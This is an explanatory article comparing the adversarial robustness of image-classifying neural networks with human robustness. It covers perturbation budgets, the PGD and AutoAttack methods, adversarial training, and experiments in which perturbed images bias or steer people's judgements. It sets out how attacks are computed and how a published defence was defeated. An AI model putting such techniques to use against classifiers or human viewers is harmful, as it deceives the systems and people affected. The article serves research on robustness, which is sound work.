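# Robustness of Neural Networks to Adversarial Images Compared with Human Robustness

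## How robustness is measured in networks and in people

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cat" or "school bus". The best classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs and match or beat people on some of those collections. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that adding a faint, specially computed pattern to a photograph could make a network return a completely wrong label, such as "ostrich" for a school bus, while the photograph looked the same to a person.

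An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a particular classifier gives the wrong answer. A classifier is robust to the extent that it still gives the right answer. Researchers have long used people as the standard of comparison. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, called the gap between humans and machines "astonishingly large". Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, wrote that after a decade of work networks were still "nowhere near as robust as human vision", or at least that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. Because of how researchers measure robustness, the usual experiments can support only the second claim, which is much weaker.

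Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that an adversarial image has to cause a mistake. The change to the image does not have to be invisible, and the mistake does not have to be a disagreement with people. If the definition included either requirement, no adversarial image could fool a person, which would rule out comparing people with networks.

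### Perturbation budgets

An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), the largest change the attacker may make. They measure the change with a norm, a rule that turns a pattern of pixel changes into one number.

The ℓ∞ norm ("ell-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value. Each pixel in a digital colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8, so a mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. That is about 3% of the full range, but the attacker can change all the values at once and choose the direction separately for each. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of photographs in ten classes, are 32 pixels on a side, so the attacker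 can change 3,072 values.

The ℓ2 norm measures the overall length of the change to an image. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. For this norm, the values are usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes, has 150,528 values. An ℓ2 budget of 3 would let an attacker shift every value by about 2 steps out of 255, or turn three pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, give the greatest possible distance between two images of this size as about 388, and the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs as about 130.

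Perturbation sizes are not directly comparable across norms or image sizes. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 on a 224×224 image. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for defended networks, limits perturbations to 8/255 under ℓ∞ or 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet.

These norms are not meant to describe what a real attacker would do. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of limit highly restricted but defend it because it is precise enough to test. It also rests on the assumption that a small enough change does not alter the true label, which a later section discusses.

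### Computing an attack

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), adjusts the picture to raise the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label. Training instead lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, which the attack leaves unchanged.

The attacker starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget, and computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the direction of change that would raise the loss. The attacker moves every value one small step in that direction. Where a value has now strayed outside the budget, the attacker pulls it back to the limit, and then repeats the whole procedure. In symbols, with x for the image, δ for the change so far, α for the step size and L for the loss:

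δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(gradient of L at x + δ) )

where "clip" keeps every entry of δ between −ε and +ε.

Fooling a standard network, meaning one trained on ordinary images with no defence, takes few steps. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet network at 4/255. Against defended networks, some images take thousands of steps, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones.

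PGD can also fail against a network that isn't robust. If the network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and the attacker has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a published defence for CIFAR-10. They divided the network's raw outputs by a constant, which changes none of its answers, and PGD went from nearly useless to effective.

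Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 networks it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy against it.

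### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every change the budget allows. Those changes include leaving the image unaltered, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered images labeled correctly.

Researchers cannot check every allowed change to an image. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) notes that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which makes it infeasible in practice. Researchers instead report the accuracy that remains after the strongest attacks they have. That figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find a harmful change that current attacks miss. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the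 gap between a network's true worst-case loss and its loss under a particular attack the network's "obscurity" to that attack. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether the network is robust or the attack is weak.

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, one optimisation nested inside another:

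min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ to each training image that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the attacked images, which adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss. In practice, the trainer runs a short PGD attack on every batch of images before each update. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at about nine times that of a normal step. From here on, a "robust network" means one trained this way, though it is robust only to the kind and size of change used in its training.

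Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The larger of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks scored 95.2% on clean images with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Under their strongest attack at 8/255, the adversarially trained version scored 45.8%. Results have since improved. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Robust networks on that track still average 7.6 points less clean accuracy than standard networks of the same or a similar design.

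### Testing people

A network always picks one label from a fixed list. To get comparable answers from people, experimenters use a forced-choice task, in which the person must also pick one label from a fixed list and cannot answer "both" or "don't know".

Elsayed and colleagues ran a laboratory version with 38 people. Each sat 61 cm from a screen in a dim room and looked at a cross. A picture then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each, which cut short any further processing of the picture. The person had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, for instance "cat" or "dog". The experimenters limited the time because people make almost no errors on clear photographs when they have plenty of it, so a small effect of the attack would not show up in their scores. They also wanted to limit the brain's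 use of feedback connections, since the networks they attacked had none.

Gaziv and colleagues tested 119 people online under more relaxed conditions. Each picture stayed up for 200 milliseconds with no masking pattern after it. Nine labelled buttons then appeared in random positions, and people could take as long as they liked to choose one. Blind guessing scores 50% with two buttons and about 11% with nine, so raw scores from the two designs are not directly comparable. A later section covers other ways that exposure time and the list of answers can shift human scores.

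Online volunteers sometimes click without looking. To catch this, Gaziv and colleagues mixed ten calibration trials into each session of 130, showing only a blue circle or a blue triangle. Errors on these trials indicate inattention, and their rate is used to estimate the person's lapse rate, the share of trials answered at random. The usual correction assumes that a person answers at random on a share λ of trials and otherwise has accuracy p. With k buttons, the observed accuracy is then (1 − λ)p + λ/k, and the experimenter solves for p. Ten trials give only a coarse estimate. With nine buttons, one error in ten implies a lapse rate of about 11%, which would raise an observed score of 80% to nearly 89%. Because a single stray click can change a score this much, a stable average requires many people and many pictures.

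### Direct and transferred attacks

PGD needs the gradient, which depends on every weight in the network. Researchers have all of a network's weights in a file, so they can mount a direct attack (also called "white-box"), which is computed with full knowledge of the system being tested.

No such file exists for a brain, and Gaziv and colleagues say that they cannot perform white-box attacks on the human visual system. Experimenters instead compute the attack against a network and show the resulting picture to a person. This is a transferred attack, meaning one computed against one system and then tried on another. Images made to fool one network often fool a second, and how often a transferred attack works depends on how alike the two systems are.

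Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD at 8/255, computing the attack against different networks in turn. The network's measured robustness depended heavily on which one they used.

| Source of the attack | Accuracy of the robust network |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| Copy of the network with standard training, 7 steps | 86.0% |
| Separate copy with the same adversarial training, 7 steps | 64.2% |
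| The network itself, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| The network itself, 20 steps | 45.8% |

If the researchers had only been able to use attacks made for the standard copy, they would have concluded that the attack barely affected this network, even though its worst-case accuracy was below 46%. Anyone who tests people with images made to fool a standard network is also using attacks made for a different system, and could miss a similar weakness.

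Uesato and colleagues examined a defence that had won a public competition against more than 100 attackers, none of whom knew which defence they faced. The defence used a second network to clean up each image before classifying it. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 75% under an attack transferred from the undefended classifier and 0% under a direct attack with the same budget. Djilani and colleagues found a similar drop in attack success rates. One of the strongest transfer methods succeeded on 87.39% of images against a standard network and on 2.17% against a robust one.

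### Why a transferred attack gives only an upper bound

For a fixed set of images and a fixed budget, a person's worst-case accuracy, R, is the share of images the person would label correctly whatever allowed change an attacker picked. T is the person's accuracy on the same images under changes borrowed from some other system, all within the same budget. Each borrowed change is one of the allowed changes, so if the person would label an image correctly under every allowed change, they would also do so under the borrowed one. Therefore R ≤ T.

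People are not perfectly consistent, and the same person may label the same picture differently on two occasions. The argument survives this. Replace "right or wrong" with the probability of answering correctly. The lowest probability over all allowed changes cannot exceed the probability at the borrowed change, and averaging over images preserves the inequality. (A measured T still carries the ordinary sampling error of any experiment.)

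So the person's worst-case accuracy can be no higher than T, but it could be any amount lower. Someone who labels 95% of borrowed images correctly could have a worst-case accuracy of 94% or 5%.

To see how this affects a comparison, suppose someone can directly attack two observers, A and B.

| | Attacks built for A | Attacks built for B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy of B | 80% | 50% |

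Two equally robust observers can appear unequal, even when their scores are measured correctly, if an experimenter builds attacks for only one of them. Under attacks built for observer A, A might score 50% and observer B 80%. Under attacks built for B, the scores would be reversed. A fair comparison uses each observer's score under attacks built for that observer, which in this example is 50% for both. This comparison isn't possible between a network and a person, because nobody can build an attack for the person. Experimenters can only test both on attacks built for the network, which makes the person look more robust.

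When people do better than a network on images built to fool that network, the result doesn't show which is more robust, because the images weren't built to fool people. Carlini and colleagues base their "astonishingly large" gap on this kind of comparison. An adversary can reduce a network's accuracy to the level of guessing, far below that of "the most uninformed human", but the human wasn't attacked in the same way. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images built to fool the team's own network, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the resulting scores do not represent how people would perform under an attack aimed at people.

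Standard networks are still less robust than people. Salvatore and colleagues report 0% robust accuracy at 8/255 for one standard CIFAR-10 network. No observer can score lower than that, so the human score adds nothing to the comparison. It matters only when people are compared with robust networks, since people could score higher or lower than those networks.

The comparison is more informative when B scores lower than A on the attacks built for A. If B scored 30% on them in the invented table, while A still scored 50%, B's worst-case accuracy would be at most 30%. If the attack on A was also close to exhaustive, A's worst-case accuracy would be close to 50%, and A would be more robust than B at that budget. The same reasoning applies to a real network and a real person, provided that the original labels still fit the altered images.

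A network's score under direct attack is also an upper bound on its robustness, though usually a much tighter one than the human score. Decent evidence suggests that it is tight for adversarially trained networks. Uesato and colleagues attacked one with a method that uses no gradients, which succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, plain PGD typically gives a score within one percentage point of the full RobustBench bundle. For other kinds of defence the bound has often been loose, as the 13 networks that lost more than ten points to AutoAttack show. If people scored two or three points below a network, that would therefore prove little, but a deficit of forty points against an adversarially trained network would be hard to attribute to weak attacks on the network.

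Gaziv and colleagues tried to reduce the asymmetry by comparing people with a second network instead of the targeted one. The second network had the same design but was trained from a different random starting point, so both it and the people faced an attack made for the target. This is fairer than using the target itself, but it still favours the people because the second network is much more like the target than any person is. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, attacks made using a network with the same design and adversarial training as the target reduced the target's accuracy to 64.2%, while attacks made using a network with the same design but standard training left it at 86.0%.

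## Experiments that show people images made to fool standard networks

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers published four main studies of how people respond to images made to fool standard networks. Accounts of this work often run together three claims of very different strength:

- People can guess the network's answer. Given an odd picture and a list of labels, they pick the network's label more often than blind guessing would.
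- The perturbation biases people. It shifts their choices slightly towards the network's answer, whether or not anyone makes a mistake.
- The perturbation fools people. They give a wrong answer even though the right one is available, and they would have chosen the right one for the original picture.

There is good evidence for guessing and for bias, but the evidence for fooling comes mainly from one experiment that used large perturbations and very short exposures.

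### Brief exposures

To make their images more likely to fool people, Elsayed and colleagues computed each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once, raising the probability that the ten, averaged together, gave to a chosen wrong class. For the main test, they kept an attacked image only if it fooled all ten. A change that fools ten different networks is more likely to fool another network that the attacker has never seen, and the researchers hoped the same would be true of people.

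Elsayed and colleagues also put a layer in front of each network to imitate the eye. Human vision is sharpest at the centre of gaze, so a fine pattern in the corner of a picture might fool a network but be invisible to someone looking at the middle. The layer blurred each part of the image more the further it was from the centre, based on measurements from macaque monkeys and the viewer's distance from the screen. The attack then had to rely on detail that a person could see. They suspect that the blurring and the large ensemble both helped, but their evidence is how a single picture of a cat looked with and without them.

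Each person sorted pictures within a pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The perturbations were limited to 32/255 under ℓ∞, eight times the RobustBench limit for ImageNet, and people could see them. Some pictures were clean and some were attacked (a cat pushed towards "dog", for example). For a third set, the experimenters turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. The upside-down pattern is just as large and has nearly the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the picture and barely affects networks. One network left out of the ensemble scored 85% to 93% on these control pictures, depending on the pair of classes, and 9% to 13% on the attacked ones.

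People also did worse on the attacked pictures, but not by much. Some of the 38 participants worked on more than one pair of classes, which gave 91 sets of scores. Accuracy on attacked pictures was lower than on clean ones in 69 sets, and lower than on the upside-down controls in 61.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by an overlapping team, reports that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control (95% confidence interval). Its first experiment, which gave this result, had the same number of people, group sizes and budget as the 2018 study, so it is almost certainly the same data and not a replication. The true interval may be a little wider, because the test seems to treat the 91 sets of scores as independent even though they came from 38 people.

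More errors could mean that the perturbation made cats look like dogs, or merely that it obscured the cats. The control with the perturbation flipped upside down can't tell us which, because the attack often works by breaking up the object's outline, and flipping the perturbation moves it off that outline.

Elsayed and colleagues also ran a better test, in which neither available answer was correct. They took a picture of something unrelated, such as an aeroplane, perturbed it towards one of two classes, such as "cat" or "dog", and asked people to choose between those two. The perturbation limit was slightly larger, at 40/255, and they kept any image that fooled at least seven of the ten networks. If the perturbation only degraded the picture, people would have no reason to prefer the class it targeted. They chose that class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The preference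 was statistically significant among their faster answers but not among their slowest ones. This is evidence that the perturbation biased people's choices, and it is harder to explain away than the extra errors.

It is less clear whether the short exposure made people vulnerable. Elsayed and colleagues say that their perturbations generally don't change the answer of someone with unlimited time. Their evidence is the printed examples, which readers can look at themselves, and a follow-up survey in which 13 participants took a longer look at a spider that many had mistaken for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat and dog task online with no time limit and a different group of about 50 people. The error rate was 13.5% on attacked pictures and 8.9% on controls, and that gap of 4.6 points is within the range measured with brief flashes. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that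 some of the original effect may therefore be due to the perturbation covering up parts of the animal.

### Guessing the network's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, collected images that other researchers had published, none designed with human vision in mind. They told people that a machine had labeled these images in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels. Each experiment had a separate group of 200 online participants, except the last, which had 400.

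Zhou and Firestone's first four experiments used 48 "fooling images", abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had modified until AlexNet, an influential early image network, labelled them with high confidence as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Other experiments used patterns resembling television static, handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects covered in a misleading texture. Most of the images looked very different from a photograph with a faint pattern added.

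In the simplest version, people saw an abstract pattern with two labels, the network's own and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 pictures. They chose the network's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone then made the task harder by replacing the random label with the network's second choice, so that a round golden blob might be a "bagel" or a "pretzel". They also tried showing all 48 labels at once. In one version they dropped the story about the machine and just asked, "What is this?" People still matched the network more often than chance.

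For most experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who scored above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalyzed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated how often people agreed with the network.

| Pictures | Answers to choose from | People above chance | Average agreement | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
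| Abstract patterns | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns ("What is this?") | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static | 8 pictures for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
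| Textured 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that participants truly recognised most of the objects, and they did not claim that people were fooled. They distinguished looking like something from appearing to be it. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A network's output cannot show that difference because the network has to pick a label, and the experimenters had required participants to do the same.

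Zhou and Firestone also doubted that their result would extend to the faintest perturbations. In a well-known example, a network labels a slightly altered panda a gibbon, and they did not expect people to be able to identify that label even in a forced choice. They attributed this partly to the limits of the eye, an argument that a later section examines. Their experiments therefore provide very little evidence about robustness to perturbations within the small size limits that researchers use to test networks.

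### The dispute over how much people agree

Dujmović and colleagues first objected to how Zhou and Firestone counted agreement. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, random guessing gives one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of people guessing at random would be counted as agreeing. The actual figures of 88% and 90% are much higher, so people were getting something from the pictures. But these percentages sound like near-universal agreement, when the average person matched the network on about 5 of the 48 pictures. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on even half.

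Zhou and Firestone chose the original measure because raw scores also depend on attention, motivation and how long people spend on each picture. Dujmović and colleagues accept that it is a reasonable way to test whether agreement is above chance, but it doesn't measure how much agreement there is.

*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), an independent reanalysis in a blog post, had already made a similar criticism. It counted a person as above chance only if the confidence interval around their own score excluded chance. This cut the share of people above chance from 91% to 31% for the choice between the network's first and second labels, and from 81% to 8% for the television static. The 8% figure is misleadingly low because each person had only eight trials with the static. Under the post's 99% interval, they needed to match the network on five of them to count, so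 someone with a real but modest ability would usually fail.

The post's analysis of individual answers is more useful. In the digit experiment, people mostly answered "8" whichever digit the network had chosen, so it is hard to say they were inferring the network's choice. In the experiment with images resembling television static, people improved over the eight trials, and Zhou and Firestone suggested that practice was helping. But all eight pictures were on the screen in every trial, so people could also have improved by ruling out pictures they had already used.

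Average agreement also hides large differences between pictures. In the 48-label experiments, Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns. When people were asked what the picture was, a majority chose the network's label for only one, a picture labelled "chain-link fence" that does look like one. For about three-quarters of the patterns, the most popular human answer differed from the network's. Zhou and Firestone had pointed out that the network's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the patterns, against about 10% by chance. Both results fit the idea that people use colour and shape to rule out most of the labels and then guess among the rest.

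Dujmović and colleagues tested that idea in five new experiments with 200 people each. In the first, people saw ten of the abstract patterns, each with four labels. The network called one pattern, which contained a glowing orange curve, a volcano. When the three other labels were random, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of pictures, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. When another group saw alternatives that also fitted the picture, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%. The experimenters picked these alternatives by eye, so the exact figure depends on their judgement. But the network was more than 99% confident in "volcano" even though its thousand labels included all of those alternatives, while people apparently saw only something orange and curved.

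The choice of picture mattered just as much. The algorithm had produced five patterns for each label, and a separate group of people picked out the ones that looked most and least like the named object. Agreement with the network's labels was well above chance for the best patterns and below chance for the worst. This difference is unsurprising, since people had selected the pictures by resemblance. But the network was equally confident about both sets, so it wasn't responding to the resemblance that people were using.

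For some kinds of image, people agreed with the networks no more often than chance. These included noise-like patterns evolved to fool a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and new static-like images that Dujmović and colleagues made with a gradient attack on two ImageNet networks. People had to choose which of three images matched a label, and they did not match any image to its label more often than chance. By contrast, agreement was 29% on Zhou and Firestone's television static, where each picture had a small, faint object near the middle.

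To check whether the patterns only exploited quirks of one network, Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks confidently gave the same label. If networks and people see alike, these patterns should also work better on people, but they didn't. People's agreement with the networks was again above chance when the alternative labels were random, and it fell slightly below chance when the alternatives fitted the picture.

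The title of an earlier version of the critique, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), was too strong, because people can decipher some of these images when given a short list of unlike labels. The 2020 paper argues more defensibly that agreement between people and networks is weak and depends heavily on the images and answer choices. The journal *eLife* lists Firestone as a reviewer of the 2020 paper, so he had a chance to respond before publication. Researchers still dispute how much weak agreement can tell us about whether people and networks recognise objects in similar ways. Neither paper shows that people mistake an altered photograph for something else.

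### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues returned to photographs with faint perturbations, using budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. The smaller budgets are in the range researchers use against networks. People nearly always name the object correctly at these sizes, so an ordinary labelling task would show almost no effect. The experimenters needed a task in which the object gave no clue to the answer.

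They showed two altered copies of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The pictures stayed up until the person chose. Both copies had the same main content, so any consistent preference had to come from the perturbations. There were three versions of the task, with 389, 396 and 389 online participants:

- Both copies showed a cat. One perturbation made networks more confident that it was a cat and the other made them less confident.
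- Both copies showed something else. One perturbation pushed networks towards "cat", and the other was the same pattern flipped left to right.
- Both copies showed something else. One perturbation pushed networks towards one wrong class and the other towards a different wrong class, such as "cat" and "truck". In some blocks people chose the more cat-like copy and in others the more truck-like one.

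Each version makes up for a weakness in another. Sharpening a photograph of a cat might make it look more cat-like without adding any hidden cat features, but sharpening can't explain a preference between "cat" and "truck" perturbations on a picture of an omelette. The flipped pattern has the same size and statistics as the original pattern, but the two may not be equally visible once added to a picture. The cat and truck version avoids this problem because people saw the same kind of pair and their choice changed with the question. However, asking which of two omelettes is more like a cat is strange, and people may interpret the question in different ways.

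People leaned in the direction the networks predicted in all three versions. Averaged over the four budgets, the bias was between 3 and 7 percentage points above 50%. It grew with the size of the perturbation and was detectable even at the smallest budget. Pictures that swayed a separate network more also tended to sway people more, though the correlations were weak (between 0.13 and 0.29).

In the version of the experiment with two rival classes, people made the choice the perturbation favored on 52% of trials at ε = 2. Veerabadran and colleagues gave the same choices to a network under a transferred (black-box) attack, and it made the favored choice on 85.3% of them.

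The difference between 52% and 50% is small, but the experiment measured the average precisely enough to distinguish it from chance. The reported effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.18, which means that the average bias was 0.18 times the standard deviation of people's scores. If the bias was 2 points, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the standard error of the average for 389 people was about 11/√389, or 0.56 points. The measured bias is roughly three and a half times the standard error, and luck alone would produce a result that extreme less than once in a thousand experiments.

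So the effect is reliable but tiny. The average person went with the perturbation in 52 of every hundred choices. They would get the same score if the perturbation decided 4 of those choices and they flipped a coin for the other 96. For the network, the perturbation would decide about 71. The large number of participants made the human bias detectable, since a single person would need to judge some 2,400 pairs before a score of 52% could be told apart from coin-flipping at the usual 5% threshold.

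The 50% baseline also exists only because the experimenters removed the right answer, so nobody in these three experiments had to say that an omelette was a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to name single attacked pictures, people made relatively few errors even at ε = 16. These results are evidence that small perturbations bias people, but not that they fool them. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), describing the work for Google DeepMind, were careful to write that human judgements are "systematically influenced". Veerabadran and colleagues go further by suggesting that perturbations might subtly change how trustworthy a politician looks in a photograph, but they tested only categories of objects and did not try to influence anyone's opinion.

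The kind of network used to make a perturbation has some effect on how people respond to it. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small neighbouring regions, with a self-attention network, which can relate any part of the image to any other. They showed 396 people one perturbed picture from each network and asked which was closer to the target class. People clearly favoured the pictures from the self-attention network. Its perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's choices were weakly correlated with edge strength. But when the two networks were tested separately, people's choices agreed with the perturbation 52.5% of the time for self-attention and 51.5% for convolution, a difference that could be due to chance.

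These attacks were all transferred, so 52% is not an upper limit on how much a small perturbation could sway people. Perturbations made with robust networks have much larger effects on people, as the next section describes.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly extended these experiments instead of repeating them. The human test in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) offers a "Cannot tell" button alongside ten class labels, which deals with the guessing that complicated the dispute over Zhou and Firestone's results. Without that button, a lucky guess looks the same as recognition once an image has lost most of its information.

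*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes pictures made to lie on a network's border between two labels. Researchers used them to find images on which people disagree, and then to steer particular people's answers. Steering succeeded most often for pairs such as frog and turtle, or crab and insect. Such pictures may have no clearly correct label, so steering a person's answer shows that the person was biased, but not necessarily fooled.

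Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether adversarially trained networks see images as people do. They searched an image generator's output for pictures that two of these networks confidently labeled differently. They made 1,008 such pictures using four networks, and 60 people chose between the two labels with no time limit. Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. A participant's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants about 86% of the time.

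The scores near 50% are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem, because the two networks disagree on every picture. Whenever one matches a person, the other does not, so the average over all four must be about 50% whatever people answer. The scores do show that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the rest. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were therefore not just ambiguous, because people shared a way of reading them that the networks had only partly learned.

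## Experiments that show people images made to fool robust networks

Images made to fool standard networks shift people's choices by a few percentage points under most limits on how much an image can be changed. Gaziv and colleagues found almost no effect when they used a standard network to alter photographs of animals. When they used a robust network with the same limit, people gave an answer other than the original animal about 90% of the time.

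### Disrupting and steering

People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose among nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Gaziv and colleagues call the network used to compute an attack the guide. They used four guides with the same convolutional design, ResNet50. One was a standard network, and the others had adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

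They ran two kinds of attack with each guide. A disruption attack pushes the guide away from the correct category towards any wrong one. A steering attack pushes the guide towards one chosen wrong category, so a photograph of a dog gives eight different pictures, one aimed at "cat", one at "frog" and so on.

The 90% figure comes from disruption attacks at a budget of 30, with the guide trained at 3. Someone pressing one of nine buttons at random would be wrong 89% of the time, so the figure may just mean that the attack made the pictures unrecognizable.

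The steering results show that this is not the full explanation. At the same budget, people chose the attacker's category about 60% of the time, against 11% for blind guessing. Even 11% is too high a baseline, because people looking at a clear photograph don't guess. They were wrong on 11.6% of unaltered photographs, and if those errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong categories, people would choose each one about 1.5% of the time. Gaziv and colleagues also blended in a real photograph from the target category, but within a budget of 30 this never made people choose that category more often than its baseline.

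Steering also worked from other starting images. The success rate was 51% for photographs of the same nine categories from outside the original collection, 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise. The noise result is the weakest evidence, because noise contains no competing object and the altered pictures were often unconvincing. People may have been guessing from a hint, as they did with Zhou and Firestone's abstract patterns. When a photograph of a dog was steered successfully, people chose another category even though "dog" was one of the options. That meets the stricter standard of fooling people if "dog" is still the right answer for the altered picture, which a later section examines.

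The effect doesn't depend on a brief glimpse. The supplement to the conference version of *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* gives disruption rates for exposures from 17 to 800 milliseconds. The rates were roughly flat from 100 milliseconds upwards, with little or no increase at shorter exposures. This test used a budget of 20 rather than 30, and 800 milliseconds is still less time than people usually spend on a puzzling picture. But Elsayed and colleagues had needed flashes of about 65 milliseconds and a masking pattern to get a much smaller effect.

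### How large a budget of 30 is

Gaziv and colleagues chose a perturbation length of 30 as the upper end of the range in which people were supposed to be stable. When they added random noise of that length to photographs, people's error rate went from 11.6% to 13.4%, well within the margin of error. An attack of that length is also less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130.

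A change of length 30 is large by the standards of research on networks, though. Spread evenly, it moves every pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255. The RobustBench limit for ImageNet allows each value to move by up to 4 steps, which gives a maximum length of about 6 on an image of this size.

The comparison with the distance between photographs can also make the budget seem smaller than it is. Length is the square root of the summed squared differences, so if the difference between two photographs is spread evenly over their area, a budget of 30 is enough to replace about 5% of the picture. That is a square of 52 by 52 pixels, enough room for a small but recognisable frog. The attacks don't paste in squares, but by this calculation the budget leaves room for real changes of content. In random noise of the same length, nearly all the changes cancel out to the eye.

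The attack budget was also 30, ten times the budget used to train the most effective guide. Training at 3 does not directly teach a network how to respond at 30. Gaziv and colleagues note that there was no guarantee the guide would still find changes that mattered to people so far outside its training range.

### Why robust training makes attacks meaningful to people

A standard network can use any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint ones that people don't notice. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a very small edit, which changes the network's answer while the photograph looks the same to people.

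During adversarial training, the attacker reverses such patterns in every batch of images, so they stop predicting the label and the network has to rely on features that take a larger change to alter, such as the shape of an ear or the texture of fur. The smallest change to an image that changes the network's answer then has to alter those features, many of which people use too. Researchers call this property "perceptually aligned gradients", meaning that changing a picture in the direction that raises the network's score for "cat" makes it look more like a cat.

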